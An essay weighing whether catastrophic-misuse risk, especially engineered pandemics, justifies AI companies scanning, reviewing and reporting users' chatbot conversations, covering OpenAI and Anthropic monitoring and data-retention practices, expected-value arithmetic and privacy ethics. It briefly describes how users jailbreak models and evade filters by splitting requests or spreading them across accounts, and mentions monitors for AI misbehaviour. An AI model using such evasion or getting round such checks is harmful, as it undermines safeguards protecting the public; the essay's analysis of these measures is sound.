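# Whether catastrophic stakes justify reading individual AI conversations

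## What reading an AI conversation involves and who does it now

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude usually run on computers that the companies own or rent, so the companies can check what people type for misuse. Their software scans messages as they arrive, their staff read some of what the software flags, and the companies occasionally give a user's name or messages to the police. They look for fraud, hacking, child abuse images and threats of violence. They also look for catastrophic misuse, which means deliberately using an AI system to help cause mass casualties or comparable damage. The usual example is a disease that someone has deliberately made more dangerous. More than a billion people now use these systems, and almost none of them plan catastrophic misuse. The moral question is whether the chance of stopping someone who does justifies reading what the others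 write.

"Reading" an AI conversation can mean several different things. In automated scanning, software scores or flags a conversation, and no person sees it. In human review, a person, usually an employee or contractor, reads a conversation that the software has flagged. In referral, the company passes a user's identity or words to the police or another authority on its own initiative. Other steps fall in between, and the number of people affected varies widely from step to step.

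### From the scan to the police

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's September model, describes a two-tier check that runs on all conversations. The first tier is a fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which checks only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Messages on those topics go to a slower model trained to reason about safety, which compares the chatbot's answer with a list of threat types and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk one. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it composes a reply. If these classifiers detect signs of a harmful reply, the reply pauses while a separate check runs. Another monitor looks for misbehaviour by the AI, rather than the user, in conversations where the model acts through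 software tools.

Anthropic also scans conversations, but it handles flagged ones differently. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier that sends flagged biology requests to a weaker model, which answers in place of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifier diverted almost all biology questions, and the company knowingly accepted many false positives, meaning innocent conversations wrongly flagged. Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards* reports that diversions happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, across all guarded subjects. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. The diversion is automatic, and Anthropic does not say that it prompts a human to read the conversation.

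Deeper automated analysis compares what one user, or a group of linked users, has asked over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, notes in its survey of safeguards against biological misuse that a filter may miss a harmful request once the user has split it into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set threshold for biological or chemical risk may go to this deeper review, for instance after repeated attempts to get practical help that the company's rules forbid. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts reach this stage. The Forum concedes that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

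People then review only some of the flagged accounts. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) promised always-on monitors for suspicious biological activity, with human review "when needed". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April statement about violence in general, describes the review more clearly. The reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because a flag alone may not capture what the person meant. The reviewer can then dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass the case up for closer human attention. Reviewers work inside secure systems, under confidentiality rules.

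Neither company says how much human review it does. OpenAI reserves its most thorough investigations for "a limited subset of cases", which is probably true but not very informative, because a small fraction of a very large population is still many people. If reviewers opened the chats of one user in 100,000, a service with a billion users would have 10,000 people's chats read.

According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of rule-breaking accounts since February 2024. The cases it chose to describe publicly were scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns. These cases show that OpenAI's monitoring can find common kinds of organised abuse, but they are no evidence either way about whether it can find a would-be mass murderer.

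After review, the company can act against the account. In biology cases, OpenAI's listed measures escalate from extra monitoring to stricter blocking and loss of the strongest biological capabilities, and then to suspension or a ban. OpenAI may also invite the user to apply to its programme for vetted life-science organisations, which get more help with sensitive work but are still monitored. If OpenAI closes an account over violence, the user may appeal, and OpenAI also tries to find and close that person's other accounts.

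Most enforcement stays between the company and the user. For violence in general, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", a standard it has reworded since 2025. Its 2025 statement on biology sets a vaguer standard, under which the company "may notify relevant law enforcement" in "egregious cases". Imminence is a better test for a shooting planned for a particular date than for an attempt to make a weapon out of a pathogen, which would presumably take months. For most of that time the person would look like someone doing laboratory work, so an outsider might never be able to identify a moment of imminent danger. Anthropic's published rules on stored business data do not mention going to the police, though this does not show that the company never would.

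Google's practice is less clear. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have all published safety frameworks that commit them to safeguards against large-scale misuse. The Forum lists automated monitoring of users' prompts and models' answers among the available tools. Only some members' frameworks include monitoring users' behaviour over time, whether by hand or by software. The Forum does not say which members these are, so Google's rules cannot be inferred from OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

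### What the companies keep

Messages can be scanned one at a time without an archive, but comparing them across weeks requires one. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look unremarkable, and the attempt becomes apparent only from the series.

Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans, but many businesses had bought an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing the request. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage. By default, none of its staff can open the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag,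 and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The policy sets no limit on how long Anthropic can keep flagged material. OpenAI's April statement on violence gives no retention period for flagged chats.

Business customers objected to the data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under the rule, and that Microsoft had restricted their use internally. OpenAI announced a workaround in August, and Anthropic announced its own within about two weeks.

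OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company was then testing with early customers. The customer's text stays on computers the customer controls, or is stored on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any alert. OpenAI's staff do not get the text even when the software flags it. The customer investigates and may share the material to appeal. The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

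Anthropic's version is similar. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. The traffic can be stored in the customer's own cloud account. The systems send flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic needs to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the systems in phases from autumn 2026. As an interim measure, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, which also applies to the November 2026 model Fable 5.2, lets eligible organisations use zero data retention for their own internal purposes for a limited time.

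The AI company does not store these customers' conversations and its staff do not read them, but automated systems still scan them. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, and OpenAI checks each interaction automatically.

Large organisations with lawyers and bargaining power won these terms. More than 100 customers helped design Anthropic's scheme, including several of the biggest American banks. People with personal accounts have not negotiated anything similar. If software and the customer's own staff are enough protection at a bank, it is fair to ask why a private person should accept more scrutiny. One answer, which may not satisfy everyone, is that a bank has a compliance department to investigate a flag, whereas a private person has no one but himself to do it.

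### Why chats are different

Chatbot conversations often reveal more about a person than the other records that companies and governments have long examined. A bank record shows that a payment went from one account to another. A search query is a few words long and shows roughly what somebody wanted to know. A conversation with a chatbot can run to thousands of words and often includes the person's reasons, such as a fear or something a doctor told them. It can also include drafts of letters they never sent and their answers to the chatbot's questions.

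In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on users in distress, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", but it was prepared to call the police about planned harm to others. The company was therefore weighing privacy against the kind of harm at stake. Whitford (2026), in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, reported that an Anthropic lawyer, Mengyi Xu, had ranked the tension between safety and user privacy among the "hardest questions" the company faces day to day.

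Newer uses of AI expose more of a user's information. An AI agent, which carries out a task by itself over hours or days, may work through a user's files, messages and accounts. As Willing points out, it can come across far more than a customer would type into a chat window.

OpenAI argues that some dangers show only in the pattern of a long conversation, or of several, when each message alone seems harmless. The surrounding text lets a reviewer tell a novelist writing about poison from someone planning to use it, but it also contains most of the private material. A company that reads more context to make its reviews more accurate therefore also makes them more intrusive for the people it clears.

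### Why pathogens are the standard example

Unlike most weapons, an infectious disease can spread from its first victims to people the attacker never came near, so the death toll need not depend on the size or wealth of the group behind it. This is why writers on catastrophic misuse so often discuss pathogen enhancement, which means altering a disease agent so that it spreads more easily, causes more harm, or escapes immunity or treatment. OpenAI gives its biological tests priority over its chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists keeping AI from advancing "pandemic-scale threats" among the aims of safety research.

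Lack of knowledge is one barrier to a malicious person making a biological weapon, and chatbots supply knowledge. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It applied the label as a precaution after the model passed the company's marker on three of four tests, and it says further laboratory studies might change that classification. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Astra stayed below the marker on all four current tests for that level. Anthropic goes further about Fable 5, which it says could, without safeguards, give a malicious actor abilities unavailable anywhere else. OpenAI noted in 2025 that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials also remains a barrier, though not an absolute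 one.

Conversations about pathogens are also hard to sort because biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the organism they want to protect people from. It adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A scanner therefore has to distinguish perhaps one attacker, posing as a researcher, from a great many honest scientists and students whose conversations look similar.

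### Three positions

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what follows, in roughly three ways. Some think companies should read conversations because an engineered pandemic would do so much harm that even a small chance of preventing one outweighs everyone else's loss of privacy. Others think that reading the private conversations of someone who has given no cause for suspicion wrongs that person, and that no amount of benefit to others makes it right. A third group would permit limited reading if it is proportionate, meaning that it actually serves the aim, nothing less intrusive would do, and the intrusion is not excessive for what it achieves.

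People who hold any of these views can accept some steps and object to others. Someone may accept software scanning every message but object to a stranger at the company reading the conversation, and businesses with zero data retention already have roughly that arrangement. Another person may also accept a stranger reading it if the company can do no worse than close the account, and object only when the company calls the police.

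## The case that a small chance of mass death outweighs the privacy lost

The argument for reading conversations starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, Richard Posner, then an American federal judge and a prominent writer on the economics of law, applied this to disasters in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006). He supposed that a tsunami of that size comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, an average of 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system that prevented many of those deaths at moderate cost would be worth the money, even though it would sit idle in most years. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but Posner thought it would usually cost too much. People would pay that cost every year, so they should weigh it against the average yearly loss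 rather than the whole toll of one disaster.

Reading AI conversations also imposes a steady cost in order to avert a rare loss. By the same reasoning, a company should read if:

(reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe) × (loss if it happens) > (privacy cost per user × number of users) + running costs + harm to people wrongly suspected

The reduction in probability includes only attacks that reading would stop and nothing else would. It excludes cases where the chatbot would have refused to help or the attacker would have failed in the laboratory. The privacy cost is what an average user would pay to keep the company out of their chats for a year. Running costs include computers and reviewers' wages. The last term covers people who lose an account or get a visit from the police for no good reason.

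### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a billion people use a chatbot and that reading their conversations takes away privacy worth $1 a year to each of them, a total loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose also that the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Economists value a "statistical life" from the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. If workers typically want an extra $100 to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At $10 million each, 10 million deaths are a loss of $100 trillion.

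Leaving aside running costs and false suspicion for now, the expected benefit of reading exceeds its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by more than 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion divided by $100 trillion). If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, reading would need to prevent only one attack in every hundred to break even.

The other costs raise the bar, though not by much. Running costs of $1 billion a year would double the required reduction, to 1 in 50,000. If the company also wrongly accused a thousand people a year, and each accusation did $1 million of harm, the requirement would rise to about 1 in 33,000. The privacy cost and the death toll make far more difference:

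| Loss if the catastrophe happens | Break-even reduction if privacy costs $1 per user | Break-even reduction if privacy costs $100 per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extinction, counting 8 billion deaths | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| Extinction, counting a trillion future lives as well | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

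With a privacy cost of $100 and 10 million deaths, the case for reading is no longer easy to make. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000, reading would have to prevent every attack to break even. With a billion deaths, eliminating a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack would again be enough.

A pandemic that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from existing. If those lives count, even a small chance of extinction can account for most of the expected loss. For someone who values a trillion future people as much as people alive today, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would be as bad as a billion certain deaths. Posner gave future lives much less weight. For an asteroid strike that killed everyone, he only doubled the number of deaths to account for them, which would halve the break-even figure.

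The value assigned to a life also affects the result. For a smaller asteroid strike that killed 1.5 billion people worldwide, Posner used $2 million per life, compared with $7 million for an American. At $2 million, the break-even reduction in the main example is 1 in 20,000. Few defenders of reading conversations would want their argument to depend on which value is used.

Most of the benefit would also go to people who don't use the chatbot. If the 10 million victims were a random draw from 8 billion people, each user at the break-even point would give up $1 of privacy for about 12 cents' worth of extra safety. The calculation therefore supports reading conversations only if one person's safety can make up for another's loss of privacy.

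### How much privacy does a scan cost?

A supporter of reading can argue that $1 per user is too high, because software does nearly all of the reading. Writing about government surveillance in a 2005 newspaper article, Posner argued that machine collection and processing "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that sifting by computer protects privacy, because it keeps people from seeing most of the data. TeachPrivacy, the law professor Daniel Solove's blog, quotes and criticises the article.

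If Posner is right, only people whose chats a human reviewer opens lose privacy. Suppose there are 10,000 of them a year and each loses $10,000 worth of privacy. The total is $100 million, and the break-even reduction in the main example drops to 1 in a million. This is probably the best version of the argument for reading, since it limits the serious intrusion to a few people. But it assumes that users don't mind the scan itself and don't hold back what they would otherwise have typed.

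Posner generally thought of privacy as largely a way to conceal truths that would make our personal goals harder to achieve if others knew them. Calo (2013), in *Judge Posner's Surveillance Argument Would Not Withstand An Economic Analysis*, pointed out that such concealment can matter a great deal, because victims of domestic violence want to live free from fear and children want to avoid predators online. The average privacy cost can be small even when a few people like these lose a lot. If one user in 1,000 loses $1,000 and everyone else loses nothing, the average is $1.

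### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The example assumes that a few people could kill millions. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what societies would have to do if technology made this easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

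Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this quiet for long, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the excluded students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Nobody could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Some people would have destroyed cities out of nihilism, for ransom, or just to see what happened.

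Bostrom generalises from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

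Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Censoring a dangerous discovery at best delays its spread, since someone else will rediscover it. Restricting materials fails if they are already widely available, and threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. He also thinks reducing the number of malicious people would help little. Halving it might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, and halving the group helps only if the number needed lies between its new size and its old one.

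The remaining option is preventive policing, which for Bostrom means that a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred. He describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output.

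Like chat monitoring, the Panopticon goes from software to a human reviewer to the police, but it covers all of life. Its equipment alone would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly a thousand times the privacy cost in the main example. To justify that, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by about 1 in 90, or the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 15% of humanity by about 1 in 11,000. A much smaller reduction in risk would justify reading chats, though it would also stop far fewer kinds of attack.

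Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system, because construction takes years and the warning might come only days or hours ahead, for instance when a blogger explains how anyone could misuse a new laboratory result. A state could build the capacity early and leave most of it switched off, although Bostrom admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests that several independent parties should have to approve the system's operation and that each official should see only the information they need. OpenAI's scheme for keeping business customers' text from its own staff is a modest example of the same idea. Garfinkel (2018), in *The Future of Surveillance*, also looked for ways to gain more security from surveillance without adding to its drawbacks.

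Bostrom qualifies his argument in ways that people who cite the paper sometimes leave out. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims only a pro tanto reason for surveillance, which other reasons may outweigh, and he says its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He deliberately says almost nothing about the objections. His argument supports the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and he does not extend it to policing in general. He would begin with partial measures such as tracking key biological materials, monitoring scientists in certain laboratories and checking the backgrounds of staff.

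He put the point even more mildly in public. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report on his 2019 TED talk in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies what a general defence against black balls would require, and he acknowledged "huge downsides".

Scanning chats for signs of pathogen work seems closer to Bostrom's partial measures than to the Panopticon, so his argument does not fully support it. That argument concerns policing reliable enough to stop practically everyone. A company that reads its own users' chats falls far short of this and can only lower the risk somewhat, so the case for scanning has to rest on the break-even calculation.

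An easy route to mass destruction may not exist. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any set of capabilities is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing stays as weak as it is. Nielsen still takes the vulnerable world seriously, partly because people find new weapons through understanding and rarely by chance. A long history without an easy route to mass destruction is therefore weak evidence that none exists. As an example of misplaced confidence, Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

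### Posner and Sunstein on neglected catastrophes

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner used a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis, which Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book. The method divides what a society spends each year to avoid a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is roughly how likely the disaster would have to be for that spending to make sense.

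Posner imagined a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, for a total of $700 trillion, and raised this to $1 quadrillion to cover other harm. The US government was then spending about $2 billion a year against the threat, which would equal the expected yearly loss if the chance of such an attack were 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country was doing too little. Parson agreed and guessed that it was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but warned that nobody had a well-founded estimate.

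The method's result depends on what counts as spending. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on a talk Posner gave about the book, objected that he had left out intelligence work, military action against terrorists and medical research with defensive uses. It guessed that, with those included, Americans were already spending as if the chance were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That range falls inside Parson's, so the spending might have been about right.

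Parson also made a more basic objection, that Posner compared the total risk with total spending, when a decision about a new measure depends on how much that measure would reduce the risk. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the disaster. The break-even rule therefore uses the reduction in risk that reading achieves, not the total chance of a pandemic. An argument for reading based only on the size of the threat omits that reduction, which is the most important figure.

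Posner was willing to trade liberty for safety. According to a hostile review of his book in the libertarian Mises Daily, he called civil liberties "the point of balance between security and liberty" and gave neither side priority. In the book's chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he suggested that lawyers may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much strong measures against terrorism would reduce civil liberties.

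Parson thought Posner one-sided but found a civil-liberties argument for prevention. A catastrophic attack would surely lead governments to impose far more severe restrictions on freedom than any then under consideration, so people who care about liberty have reason to prevent one. The argument is sound, but it adds little to the loss in the example. Suppose that after the pandemic a government read everyone's chats for ten years, at a privacy cost of $100 per user each year. The total would be $1 trillion, or 1% of the loss from the deaths. A supporter of reading can give the argument more weight only by valuing privacy more highly, which also raises the cost of reading chats to prevent the pandemic.

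The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion with less arithmetic in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that people should guard against the worst outcome wherever a catastrophe is possible. His reasons include that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and that politicians delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and pays off only in the distant future. Companies face a similar temptation, because customers complain about a precaution immediately, as they did about Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, but don't thank a company for a pandemic that didn't happen.

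Sunstein's remaining argument rests on the distinction between risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't. The distinction matters because nobody can say with confidence how much reading conversations reduces the chance of a pandemic. Under Sunstein's principle, not knowing the odds doesn't justify doing nothing. But the principle doesn't favor reading conversations over other precautions, such as stricter controls on laboratory supplies, and people who fear surveillance can appeal to their own worst cases.

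### Why developers say that refusals are not enough

Companies would have much less reason to watch users if they could train chatbots never to help an attacker, but researchers have shown that people can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into giving help it would normally refuse. The Institute for Law & AI concludes in a commentary on misuse that developers therefore need monitoring to respond quickly to the first cases and stop the same person from going further.

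This argument is stronger than it may look, because monitoring and refusals fail in different ways. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, but each request also gives the company another chance to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs 200 answers and the monitor has a 2% chance of flagging each request. If those chances are independent, it will flag at least one request about 98% of the time. They won't be fully independent, since a disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. Still, even a fairly weak monitor could be useful against someone who needs a lot of help, provided the company acts on what it finds.

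In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be good enough, and that the company needed something near perfection. Even with a failure rate of one in 100,000, the filters on a service with a billion users have many chances to fail. Heidecke added that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly identify harmful uses that automated detection misses, and prevent the harm.

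There is a case for human review as well as automated scanning, because a person may recognise a plan that software has misread, and may also clear a researcher whom the software would have banned. Closing an account ends the help a person gets from it, but someone set on mass murder can open another, use a rival's chatbot or carry on without AI. The police may be the only people who can stop such a plan, so there is also a case for the company to report any it knows of to them.

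LawAI finds that American law generally gives companies enough flexibility to monitor their own services when necessary. But technology companies generally need a judge's permission to pass conversations to outsiders, The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) reports, with exceptions for child-exploitation images and for emergencies that threaten death or serious physical injury. The newspaper also reports that in 2025, after a Tesla Cybertruck exploded, OpenAI set up an internal message channel called AutoInvestigator to bring worrying accounts to its staff's attention.

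### Putting a price on privacy

Many readers will object to the whole calculation, saying that privacy has no price. Mises Daily objects more generally that cost-benefit analysis is impossible outside a market. Parson, who is friendlier to the method, says that burdens on civil liberties are "especially resistant to monetizing" and notes that Posner himself dropped the calculation when he turned to police powers, and relied on other arguments instead. The Center for Effective Government's account of the book also reports that Posner recognised the difficulty of unknowable probabilities and incalculable benefits.

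The usual reply, which applies Posner's inverse method to privacy, is that refusing to name a price still implies one. If a company believes that reading conversations would cut the yearly chance of the 10-million-death pandemic by 1 in 10,000, but declines to read them, it accepts 1,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $10 billion in the example. Leaving other costs aside, that decision makes sense in expected-value terms only if a year of privacy is worth at least $10 to each of the company's billion users, even if the company never wrote that number down.

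The reply doesn't depend on money. At the original break-even point, reading prevents 100 expected deaths a year, or one for every 10 million users. Someone who refuses to put a dollar value on lives or privacy must still decide whether to let one more person die so that 10 million people can keep their chats private for a year. Some would say yes, and they may be right. Stating the figure at least lets others check whether they would make the same choice about road safety or medicine.

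So the reply works against people who claim that nobody can compare privacy with lives, because anyone who decides whether to read conversations makes that comparison in practice. It is much weaker against people who accept the comparison but think the company has no right to make the trade. If a woman turns down $10,000 to let a stranger read her sister's diary, an economist can infer that she values the diary's privacy at more than $10,000, but she may just think she has no right to sell access to it.

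## The case that reading private conversations wrongs people whatever the sum

The woman who won't sell a look at her sister's diary thinks her sister has a right to keep it private. If she is correct, a higher offer wouldn't make the sale acceptable, and a prediction that more lives would be saved wouldn't make it acceptable to read people's AI conversations. Such a right limits what people may do to someone, even for a good cause. Philosophers disagree about whether privacy is a right of this kind, what it protects, and whether a large enough danger overrides it.

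### What the right protects

In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, defended a right "to be let alone" because they were worried about newspapers and photography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* surveys later attempts at a more exact definition. Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how much others learn about them. Ruth Gavison defined it by access, so that a person has perfect privacy when nobody else can reach them or learn about them. These two definitions give different results for a chat that sits unopened on a company's server, because the user has lost control of it but nobody has gained access to it.

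Neither definition explains why privacy is worth having. Charles Fried thought it made intimacy possible, because people mark out their friends and lovers by telling them things they don't tell others. Stanley Benn emphasized the freedom to think and act unobserved. He wrote that a man's view of what he does may change radically once he has to see it "through another man's eyes". This applies well to chatbots, because people use them to try out ideas they haven't yet decided they believe. Researchers have measured how much people censor themselves when observed, but on Benn's account a watcher changes the activity even for people who don't censor themselves.

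The republican tradition in political philosophy offers another account, which treats freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and nobody would stop him. On this view, a company wrongs people by holding unchecked power to open their conversations, even if it never opens one. Anthropic's short list of approved reviewers and its unalterable log of what they open would therefore lessen the wrong, because they restrict that power. They would lessen it further if someone outside Anthropic enforced them.

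Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is a separate right to privacy. Jeffrey Reiman's *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* quotes her 1975 remark that "nobody seems to have any very clear idea what it is". Thomson argued that the supposed right is a cluster of other rights, mainly rights over property and one's own person. Someone who steals a diary violates a property right, and someone who bugs a bedroom violates the owner's right not to have others listen in.

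Thomson's view makes reading AI conversations much harder to condemn. The user deliberately typed the words into the company's program, which runs on computers the company owns or rents. It isn't obvious which right over property or person the company would violate by looking. If the company had said it wouldn't look, the user's complaint might only be that it broke a promise. If it had said it would look, the user would have no complaint.

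Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson the same year. He doubted that people have a general right not to be looked at, which would be too broad to work. He thought people have special interests in being free from certain intrusions, and that conventions protect those interests by marking off a zone others leave alone. A society could draw this zone in many ways, so long as people generally understand and respect its limits.

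No settled convention covers chatbots yet. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports an argument about this in Canada, where OpenAI banned a user's account, without telling the police, eight months before the user carried out a mass shooting. The law professor Michael Geist said that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with chatbots. I think his comparison mostly holds. Google only carries an email, while the AI company's program is the other party to the conversation, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband isn't writing to the company's staff in any ordinary sense.

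### Side constraints and catastrophe

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which are moral limits on what people may do to someone that don't give way merely because breaking them would do more good. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would treat respect for rights as a goal and allow some violations now to prevent more later. Parson argues that a catastrophic attack would bring far harsher surveillance, which is a reason to read conversations today if privacy is a goal, but if it is a side constraint, a company may not violate one person's privacy to save other people's.

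Nozick's reason was that people are separate. When one person bears a loss so that others can gain, there is no larger being that comes out ahead, only the person who lost and the people who gained. But in a footnote he said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether a constraint still holds when breaking it would avert "catastrophic moral horror". An engineered pandemic is a clear case of such horror, so his theory does not settle the case that supporters of reading care about.

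Immanuel Kant wrote that it would be better for "the whole people" to perish than for injustice to be done. Hardly anyone would now apply this to reading a chat log. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, by Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, lists six ways for believers in moral constraints to deal with catastrophes and finds only two very plausible. One is Kant's, and the other is threshold deontology, which Moore defends. Under threshold deontology, constraints hold until the harm at stake passes some very high level, after which consequences decide what is permitted. A man may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but he may do so to save a thousand if the threshold lies in between. In a sliding-scale version, lesser wrongs have lower thresholds.

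Reading a stranger's chats is a much smaller wrong than torture, so preventing 10 million deaths would exceed any plausible threshold for justifying it. In practice, though, reading would only lower the chance of those deaths. At the break-even point of the earlier example, it lowers the yearly chance of the pandemic by 1 in 100,000, which prevents 100 expected deaths. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether to compare the threshold with the 10 million or with the 100. According to the encyclopedia, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how their constraints apply when outcomes are uncertain.

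They also have to decide whether the company must justify each intrusion separately to the person it affects, or may justify the whole programme at once. Spread over a billion users, 100 expected deaths come to one ten-millionth of a death for each person whose conversations the company reads, so a single intrusion will almost never reach a threshold. The whole programme might reach one easily, but the company would then have to justify a billion intrusions together.

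Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why torture should become permissible at a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Moore's chapter *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) opens with Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc", added by a theory desperate to escape counterexamples. Moore has compared the problem to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the number, yet some piles of stones plainly are heaps. That seems a fair answer to the demand for an exact figure, but it is little help to a company that doesn't know whether its own case is anywhere near the threshold.

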